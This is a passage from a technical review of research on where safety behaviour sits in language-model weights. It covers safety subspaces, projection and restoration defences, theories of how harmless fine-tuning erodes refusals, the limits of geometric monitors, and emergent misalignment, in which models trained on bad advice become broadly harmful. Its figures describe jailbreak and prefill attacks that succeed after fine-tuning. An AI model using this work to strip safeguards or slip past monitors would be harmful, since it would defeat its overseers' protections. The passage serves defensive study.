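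Several defences use related projections. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also allows weight changes in directions in which harmful inputs vary only slightly, and separately constrains the network's internal activity. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights. They report that safety gradients occupy few directions, that they often oppose the gradients of ordinary tasks, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. Their method removes only the conflicting part of each task gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead keeps safety training out of the directions that matter for general ability.

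### A test of whether safety has its own subspace

Some of this work makes the stronger claim that safety occupies its own subspace. For example, *LSSF* (2025) describes a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from a model's general capabilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of such claims in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

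They took candidate subspaces from two weight changes. The alignment update is the released chat model minus its base model. The safety update comes from fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. For each weight matrix, a standard decomposition lists the directions of the change in order of how much of it they account for. If the columns of U_k are the first k directions, the matrix P_k = U_k U_kᵀ keeps the part of any other change Δ that lies in those directions. The team then built two kinds of model from each later fine-tuning change Δ:

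parallel: θ + P_k Δ

orthogonal: θ + (I − P_k) Δ

The parallel model keeps only what lies in the candidate subspace, and the orthogonal model keeps everything else. The controls replace the first k directions with k random ones from the same list, or with directions from a random matrix.

They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the models' answers to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

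Neither harmful nor useful training favoured the candidate subspaces. For both, the share of a weight change's squared length inside a subspace grew in proportion to k and was the same for random subspaces. The effect on behaviour did differ. The table, calculated from the team's scores, shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning the chat models remained when the team kept half of the directions. "Random" refers to the random matrix.

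| Model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random | Harmfulness gain, alignment directions | Harmfulness gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The alignment directions strengthened harmful training in every model, but they also strengthened maths training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training is effective in these directions, and that they don't encode safety in particular. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for maths, so the alignment directions may have a small effect that is specific to safety. This is only weak evidence, because the two scores use different scales and the maths accuracies are rounded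 to two decimals.

The next experiment was closer to what a defence has to do. The team fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight change. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions, but lowered accuracy more.

Some other subspace might still have been specific to safety, so the team also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. For two updates A and B, let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be the main directions of each, k_A and k_B in number. The mode subspace overlap is

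MSO = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. In a space with d dimensions, random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k_A, k_B)/d. For example, the floor of a room and one of its walls share a line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in three dimensions would average 0.67. With 100 main directions each in 4,096 dimensions, chance gives only 0.024.

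All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts. If safety had its own subspace, the training that creates safety and the training that destroys it should share the most directions. In the chat models, however, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates did not have the highest overlap in any layer. In the models that the team had safety-tuned themselves, the maths and safety updates overlapped most, far more than the harmful and safety updates did.

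The findings were the same for a Llama model that the team safety-tuned with DPO, and no single layer of the smallest Qwen model separated safety from learning. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless requests barely changed across the projections, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the results. The findings were similar for the network's internal activity, where two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with maths prompts than with each other.

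This evidence has two weaknesses. The alignment update contains everything a model learned in post-training, including how to follow instructions, so its main directions are unlikely to be specific to safety. The safety update is a better candidate, but it made the models only slightly safer, so it may not reveal which directions in weight space matter for safety. It lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat model scored 1.74.

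### How both findings can hold

Wei and colleagues' pruning results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Pruning shows that a model needs certain weights to refuse, but those weights may also do other things, and harmful training could leave them unchanged. Both teams found that the parts of a model most important for safety are also important for its general ability.

A large overlap is also compatible with the claim that safety gradients often oppose task gradients, because the overlap formula squares its entries and so ignores sign. Two updates in exactly opposite directions have an overlap of 1. A defence that removes only the conflicting part of an update uses the sign information that this measure discards. The claim in *LSSF* that the safety subspace is isolated from general capabilities is harder to reconcile with these results.

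Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, but a region need not be linear. In the network with two hidden units, the solutions with a = b form a circle. Moving in a straight line from any point on the circle leaves it, yet the equation a₁² + a₂² = 1 describes it completely. The safe set of a language model could likewise have a short description that no list of directions can express, although nobody has found one.

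GuardSpace doesn't need a subspace that encodes safety. It holds the model's response to harmful prompts fixed, whichever weights produce it, and restricts which inputs an update can act on. Ponkshe and colleagues' matrix P_k instead restricts which outputs an update can change, so their weight experiments don't directly test this kind of defence. Their finding about internal activity is more relevant, because if harmful and ordinary prompts produce similar inputs, protecting the response to one limits what the model can learn about the other. A projection calculated once, before training, may also become outdated as the weights change.

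### What the defences cost

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) presents WSR-Tune, the newest of these methods. It treats safety as entangled with other abilities in the ordinary weights and tries to separate them by changing coordinates. Without changing the model's behaviour, it rewrites each weight matrix in terms of the directions that are most active when the model refuses harmful prompts. It then freezes the 10% of the new coefficients that matter most for safety and trains the rest.

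In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, attack success after fine-tuning was 14.7% with WSR-Tune, compared with 34.0% after freezing 10% of the ordinary weights and 18.4% after freezing half of them. The new coordinates helped less in the released chat model, where freezing important ordinary weights lowered attack success from 20.8% to 9.2% and WSR-Tune lowered it to 6.9%. Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%. Safety may be that concentrated in the new coordinates, or the change of coordinates may itself help, because common optimizers adjust each coefficient separately and so take a different path after the change. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

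Kim and colleagues also compared their method with others on school maths. Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by maths accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 3.6 / 67.3 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| Resta (adds a safety task vector) | 10.6 / 36.9 | 1.8 / 66.9 | 4.6 / 57.9 |
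| AsFT (penalises movement off the alignment direction) | 5.3 / 19.7 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| SN-Tune (freezes safety neurons) | 27.2 / 39.0 | 37.6 / 69.5 | 36.9 / 74.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 2.7 / 70.8 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

AsFT made Llama much safer but halved its maths accuracy. It reduced Gemma's accuracy by nearly as much and barely improved its safety. In the GuardSpace team's tests, AsFT improved Llama's safety without reducing its accuracy. Each team ran its competitors' methods itself, with its own training settings, so the accuracy losses in any one comparison are uncertain. SN-Tune left all three models less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is further evidence against relying on a fixed list of safety neurons.

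Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), who had no method of their own to promote, tested Safe LoRA on four models trained on harmless data in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths, the safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. The most accurate version was a much better compromise, with 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy. On a set of science questions, every version of Safe LoRA lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by at least four points. Safe LoRA improved both safety and maths accuracy for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, but it made both safety and accuracy worse for the 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained on science questions.

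Some of the safety scores are unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those answers unsafe. A model's score can also depend on the prompts used to test it. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. The same update therefore moved it further into the safe set defined by the first collection and towards the edge of the one defined by the second.

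## Theory of how fine-tuning leaves a safe region

Fine-tuning on harmless data often removes a model's safeguards, even though most directions in weight space barely affect refusals and there is no obvious reason for such training to move the weights along the few that do. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instructions, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0% to 85.7%. One theory is that training starts in a safe direction and then turns toward a dangerous one. Another is that the new examples and the safety prompts depend on some of the same directions from the start.

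### The cost of a small step

The first theory appeared in February 2026, and Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) restated it more cautiously in June. It begins with a formula for how much safety a small weight change costs. Let θ* be the aligned model and π_θ(y|x) the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model:

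D(θ) = average over safety prompts x of Σ_y π_θ*(y|x) · log[ π_θ*(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) ].

D is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible answers, refusing and complying, and the original model refuses with probability 0.99. D is 0.07 if fine-tuning lowers this probability to 0.9, and 0.64 if fine-tuning lowers it to 0.5.

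Since D is lowest at θ*, its slope there is zero, and for a small change Δ the main term is quadratic:

D(θ* + Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. For a change Δ in the weights, ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (s · Δ)², where s lists how fast the log-probability of an answer changes with each weight. Moving the weights a small distance r along a direction with curvature λ shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½λr².

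If only a few directions have high curvature, a random step has almost no effect on safety, for the same reason that random noise rarely breaks a safe model. This reasoning doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, because training steps are not random.

### How the path bends

Training moves the weights against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss, and g changes along the way. With H for the matrix of that loss's curvatures, the model's position after a short training time t is

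θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms,

where t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend. The theory predicts a loss of safety under three conditions, which together it calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Safety has few sensitive directions. There are d directions with curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
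2. The first step nearly avoids them, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions.
3. The bend leads into them, so that ‖F^½ P Hg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is then at least γt²/2 minus smaller terms. Half the square of this gives a safety loss of at least about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16. If the first step pointed into the sensitive directions, the loss would grow as t² from the beginning, and doubling the time would multiply it by four.

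A network with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, shows the effect. Its safety loss is 50a² and its fine-tuning loss is −b − ab. The first fine-tuning step changes only b. Once b is positive, raising a also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to raise a, which increases the safety loss.

| Training time | b | a | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
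| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Someone who checked only the first step would see no change in a and call the training safe. But a defence that removed the change in a from every step would keep the safety loss at zero. The February version concludes that projection defences fail unless they keep updating their directions, but its main theorem covers only training without such a defence. A fixed projection fails if the sensitive directions turn during training, but the proof treats this turning only as an error that weakens the bound. GuardSpace, which calculates its projection once, preserved safety well in its own tests. The June version's claim that static protection "can fail" is easier to defend.

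The fourth-power law also requires the safety loss to stay very close to its quadratic form along the path, which the three conditions don't guarantee. The quadratic formula for D has an error that may grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The published proof subtracts this error and then drops it without showing that it is small. In the two-weight network, the loss matches its quadratic form exactly, so this error doesn't arise.

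### What the experiments measured

The February version fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training data | Full, Qwen3-1.7B | Full, Llama-3.2-3B | LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B | LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
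| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data usually made the models more harmful, but Llama's harmfulness score didn't rise after LoRA training on summaries or maths. This counts against the February version's claim that degradation is unavoidable.

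The team then tested whether geometry predicts these scores. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and calculated vᵀFv for each fine-tuned model, where v is a compressed version of its weight change. With full fine-tuning, this overlap score separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, except for the 100 selected instructions, which looked harmless by this measure. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because the score depends on the finished weight change, it can be used to screen a fine-tuned model but not to predict a dataset's effect before training.

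The curvatures in F fell off steeply after the first few directions, as the first condition requires. This is weaker support than it seems, because a matrix estimated from 100 answers has at most 100 sensitive directions, whatever the model. The team didn't measure the bend Hg, which would have taken too much computing, or track how the safety loss grew with time, so the fourth-power law is untested in language models.

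Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence about curvature by measuring its largest value for refusals in each weight matrix, before and after fine-tuning. Extra safety training had lowered this value about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer. The factor was 1.2 when they repeated the experiment with science questions in place of refusals. Curvature measured before fine-tuning would have given little indication of this increase.

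The sharpening may be partly an effect of lost safety rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues' measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the refusal. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the squared gradient therefore becomes about 100 times larger. But this doesn't explain why the last layers became sharper while the middle ones became flatter.

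They also tested whether the first step predicts the later loss of safety. They used two methods from earlier work to choose 100 instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Attack success still reached 53–55% with one method and 62–71% with the other, compared with 63–83% for random instructions, so avoiding conflict at the start helps only partly. This fits the theory, although neither method measures the projection onto the sensitive directions of F.

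Other explanations rely less on curvature. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes changes in alignment as the sum of two forces. A rebound force depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its distribution of answers is, and a driving force depends on the training data.

### Why a local edit spreads

The second theory applies even if the path doesn't bend. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues ask how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs. They call this change spillover.

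For a model with one output, the gradient of the output on an input x gives a direction in weight space. The gradients for the m fine-tuning examples span at most m dimensions, which the team calls the fine-tuning tangent space. Their measure of overlap, written κ here, is the smallest effect that a move in this space can have on the other inputs:

κ² = minimum, over directions v of length 1 in the tangent space, of the average of (∇f(x) · v)² over the other inputs x.

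The argument is simplest for a linear model, f(x) = θ · x, where the gradient with respect to the weights θ is x. Let the rows of X be the fine-tuning inputs, and let r list how much each output has to change. Fine-tuning must find a weight change Δ with XΔ = r.

Each gradient step is a combination of the fine-tuning inputs, so Δ lies in the tangent space. If σ is the most that X can stretch a vector, then ‖r‖ ≤ σ‖Δ‖, so Δ is at least ‖r‖/σ long. On the other inputs, the average squared change is at least κ²‖Δ‖², by the definition of κ. Together these give

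average squared change elsewhere ≥ (κ‖r‖/σ)².

Suppose we fine-tune a linear model with two weights to raise its output by 1 on the input (3, 4). Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.12, 0.16), a distance of 0.2. The output on (4, 3) then rises by 0.96, nearly as much as on (3, 4), while the output on (4, −3) doesn't change. If all the inputs were ten times as large, the weights would move only 0.02, but the output on (40, 30) would still rise by 0.96. A small move in weight space therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

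The bound can also be very weak. If the fine-tuning input and the other inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, an edit to one example causes an average squared change elsewhere of only about 1/d of the squared edit. Spillover is large only if the inputs share a limited number of important directions. κ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space, so adding examples can only lower it.

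For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove the same bound up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a squared loss and a required edit small enough that the gradients hardly change during training. They tested a linear model, a network with one attention layer, and a two-layer network. Inputs of types A and B each lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the team varied how many dimensions the two subspaces shared. They fine-tuned on 32 examples of type A and measured the change on type B. As the number of shared dimensions rose from zero to six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model.

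Adding a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights made the models move much less, but spillover remained large when overlap was high. In another experiment, spillover grew as the type B inputs became more spread out and so further from the fine-tuning examples. This shows that distance between inputs does not protect against spillover, though larger inputs do produce larger output changes in a linear model.

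The spillover bound and the curvature theory apply to different cases. When the other inputs are safety prompts, the squared gradients in κ play much the same role as the Fisher matrix. If the first step avoids every sensitive direction, κ is close to zero and the spillover bound gives almost no information, but the curvature theory covers this case. If κ is large, safety behaviour changes immediately, even if the training path does not bend.

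### From change to harm

Both results give lower bounds on how much the model changes, not on how much harm the change does. A model that switches from "I can't help with that" to "Sorry, I won't do this" has changed its answer probabilities a great deal but is just as safe. The curvature theory tries to address this by assuming that the aligned model already matches the ideal distribution of answers on safety prompts, so any change is for the worse. Real models don't match that distribution. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B that Guo and colleagues tested had an attack success rate of 6.2%, so further training could have made it safer, but that improvement would count as a loss under the formula for D.

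Both theories are also local, meaning that they describe only a short stretch of training in which a quadratic or linear approximation still holds. Ordinary fine-tuning can go well beyond that stretch. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions, one of Guo and colleagues' Llama models fell from 63.1% to 27.6% on MMLU, a four-choice exam, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. A formula for small changes can't describe a drop that large.

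The first condition can hold even if the directions that affect safety also affect other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions they tested for safety also supported useful learning. Safety and maths performance can both be sensitive to the same directions, which would make maths training more likely to move the model along them.

### Defences during training

If the training path is the problem, a developer can change the path. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) lowers the loss at the nearby weight setting where it is highest, instead of at the current setting, which steers training towards flat areas. LoRA restricts the path without measuring curvature. Guo and colleagues tried both methods on models they had trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. All the models had an attack success rate of 0% before the ordinary fine-tuning.

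| Training method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Both methods helped, but they protected less well with more data. LoRA did better than ASAM in every case, so limiting the possible weight changes worked better here than seeking flat areas.

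*GradShield* (2026) filters the training data instead. It uses gradients at the starting model and a single safety prompt to estimate whether training on an example would lower a safety score, and marks the example as harmful if so. The paper reports that this works well. That result is compatible with the curvature theory if many harmful examples already push the weights in an unsafe direction at the first step, but such a filter could miss examples like Guo and colleagues' low-conflict instructions.

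*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems. Fine-tuning one of them, Granite Guardian, on 2,000 harmless instructions lowered its refusal rate from 85% to 0%. The paper's defence penalises changes in the network's internal activity along 32 directions per layer that help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It recalculates the importance of each direction every 50 training steps and strengthens the penalty when task and safety gradients conflict. With this defence, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75%.

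The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so these rates correspond to 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The method recalculates each direction's weight but keeps the directions fixed. Each weight is just the average squared activity along its direction, which is at best a rough substitute for curvature. The result shows that a penalty on internal activity can preserve refusals, but it does not test the theory about bending paths.

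### Restoring safety afterwards

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning. They want to make harmful answers less probable without losing what the model has learned. Their update is

Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and H contains the curvatures of the loss on examples the model should keep doing well on. Dividing by the curvature makes the update small in directions where those examples are sensitive.

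Suppose the task loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and that raising either weight makes harmful answers less probable at the same rate. The formula gives the update (0.01, 1). Raising both weights equally, by enough to have the same effect on harmful answers, would increase the task loss about 25 times as much. In practice, the team approximates H and updates only LoRA weights, since the full matrix of curvatures would be far too large.

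The table gives the share of harmful responses to 382 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

Restoration raised the loss on the fine-tuning task by 0.1 to 0.2, so the models kept most of what they had learned. The restored Qwen model was also more robust to random weight changes, and its VISAGE score rose from 21.1 to 56.1. But when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the restored Llama-3.1 model still gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time. The rate was 78.4% without restoration and 47.4% for the original model.

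It is unclear how much of this success comes from curvature, because the main comparison is with other defences rather than with the same update with H removed. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% after 100-example fine-tuning by training on ten safety examples, with no curvature calculation. Starting every answer with a fixed apology also lowered the attack success rate, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A model that has just left the safe set may still be close to it, and there may be several ways to bring it back.

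Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the safety structure intact, because a model's losses on different harmful examples before fine-tuning have a correlation of at least 0.77 with its losses on them afterward. But this correlation can't show that the model is still safe, because it would be 1 even if fine-tuning had made every harmful answer more probable by the same factor.

### What a monitor would have to track

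A developer who tracks only a model's distance from a safe one can miss a loss of safety. In the two-weight network, doubling the training time roughly doubles the distance but multiplies the safety loss by 16. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that models at similar distances from their starting weights can differ widely in how well they keep their broad abilities. Awasthi and colleagues' penalty reduced the distance but did not prevent spillover.

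Projecting the first update onto the sensitive directions isn't enough either, because the path can bend towards them later. A monitor would have to keep measuring the total weight change and recalculating the sensitive directions as the weights change. These checks would have to be frequent because, if the fourth-power law holds, a model that has used up half of its permitted safety loss reaches the limit after only 19% more training time.

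Even then, a geometric measure can miss a loss of safety that a behavioural test detects. In WildGuard, one of the guard models Hossain and colleagues tested, refusals fell from 35% to 5% after fine-tuning, while their measure of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01.

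## Emergent misalignment as a test case

Models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. If all these datasets moved the weights into the same region of weight space, a developer could look for misaligned models there without knowing which dataset had caused the harm. The datasets do seem to produce a shared, compact structure in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The evidence for a shared region of weight space is weaker, and most of it comes from models trained on advice, not code.

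### The original finding and its controls

Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which they had selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same coding requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made models broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the intention behind the code matters, because insecure code that nobody asked for implies a malicious author, while the same code written for a class does not.

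*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts this explanation with a simpler one, in which training on bad data changes many weights that happen to affect other behaviour too. If the first explanation is right, the model should represent what kind of author is writing before the harmful fine-tuning, and Nadaf looked for that representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The results come from one author, one model and one training method, LoRA.

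### A shared structure in the activations

Nadaf had the model write a neutral answer to a question, then fed the answer back to it under two system prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the activations could differ only because of the prompts. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four of 5,120 directions that accounted for most of the difference.

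The four subspaces overlap by 0.513 on average, on the measure that Ponkshe and colleagues applied to weight updates. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by 0.0008, about 657 times less. The structure also goes beyond writing style. When Nadaf combined the four subspaces into one with eight dimensions, the result overlapped by only 0.182 with a matching subspace for style.

Nadaf then removed the structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers to any of 83 questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the structure to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, depending on how strongly it was added. Adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

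The projection also removed the narrow skill. A score for how often the model gave the bad advice it had been trained to give fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the general ability to write as a bad character. The narrow score and the misalignment rate are also based on the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes answers generally better lowers both.

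Removing the structure from an already misaligned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The structure seems necessary for misalignment to form, but a trained model may also express the misalignment in other ways.

### Looking for the structure in the weights

Nadaf fine-tuned only the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, and removed the part of each update that would have changed their output along the structure. In another run, Nadaf kept only that part.

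| Restriction during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| Activations: none | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Activations: structure removed | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Weights: none | 26.7% | 0.902 |
| Weights: no updates along the structure | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Weights: only updates along the structure | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Blocking the updates had no effect on broad misalignment. The activation experiments trained seven kinds of matrix instead of two, so each restricted run should be compared with the unrestricted run of its own type.

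A small example shows how the two restrictions can have such different effects. Suppose harmful answers depend on activity in a direction p. One layer writes into another direction, q, with strength w, and a later layer copies the activity in q into p. Even if training can't change how any matrix writes along p, it can increase the activity in p by raising w. Removing p from the activations blocks this route and every other one.

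The harmful versions of this network form a simple region, the set of all versions with a large w. But a search limited to the weights that write along p would miss it. Similarly, Nadaf's result shows that a disposition can be compact in the activations even though the obvious translation into weight directions doesn't isolate it. The result doesn't rule out a short description in weight space.

Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights, and none removed the disposition. The first tried to separate broad misalignment from the ability to depict a bad author, but the ability fell more than the misalignment did. The second subtracted the structure's share of a misaligned model's weight change, which was only 0.3%, and this did not selectively reduce misalignment. The third stopped the writing matrices from writing along the structure. Injecting the structure into the activations still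 produced misalignment at the same strength as before, and when Nadaf extracted the structure again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

These three failures are not fully independent tests, because all three edits translated the activation structure into weights in the same way. That translation overlaps with the direction in which misaligned fine-tuning moves the weights about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf scored the edits by the probability the model assigned to prepared misaligned and aligned answers, not by judging text that the edited models generated.

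A more promising set of weight directions came from the fine-tuned models themselves. Nadaf found eight directions shared by the weight changes in three misaligned models that Turner and colleagues released, which were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The changes are about a hundred times more concentrated in these directions than chance predicts. But preventing a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights along these directions lowered judged misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, while a matching restriction on random directions did not.

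### The shape of the loss along the structure

If the loss had a flat valley leading towards misalignment, training could drift along it with almost no increase in loss. To test this, Nadaf measured how quickly a behavioural loss rises as the weights move along the eight shared directions. At an ordinary minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance. At a flatter minimum, it might grow with the fourth power, so a step of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The measured exponent was 2.001 along the shared directions and 2.002 along random ones. The method returned 4.00 on a test case built to have a fourth-power minimum, so it should have detected a flat valley of that kind.

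The eight shared directions have 6.92 times the total curvature of random ones, so on average a step along them needs to be only 38% as long to raise the loss by the same amount. Most of this curvature is in a few of the eight. A model's margin is therefore smaller along the shared directions than along random ones, as it was for fine-tuning directions in the noise experiments.

It is unclear whether this stiffness has anything to do with misalignment, because Nadaf did not build a matching set of directions from harmless fine-tuning, and those directions might be just as stiff. Such a comparison matters because Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace, and their harmless and harmful updates overlapped strongly.

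Several other weight-space tests remain undone. Nadaf restricted the eight shared directions during training but never edited them afterwards. Nadaf also did not try an edit based on the gradient of the misalignment measure. Such an edit would show directly which weights affect that measure. Nadaf did not measure the overlap between the activation structure and the shared weight directions, so the claim that they are the same structure seen in two ways is an interpretation.

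### Other evidence for a shared location

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the missing gradient test and got a more positive result. They adapted Wei and colleagues' gradient-based pruning score to find weights that help produce misaligned answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights to zero in the original model before fine-tuning it on bad advice.

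Removing the chosen weights reduced broad misalignment in every model and domain tested, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Removing weights chosen using one domain often reduced misalignment from another. Removing random weights did not have this effect. Neither did removing the weights that help a model answer harmful requests, so the two kinds of unsafe behaviour seem to depend on different weights.

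A sparse list of weights is a much better candidate for a short description than Nadaf's translated directions. But the list identifies the weights that later misalignment depends on, not where the misaligned models are in weight space. It could still help keep a model safe during fine-tuning. All three domains were forms of advice, so it remains unclear whether misalignment from training on insecure code depends on the same weights.

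Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts of the network in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked the attention heads, the units that move information between words, by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment:

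| Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The heads matter in all three models, but much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

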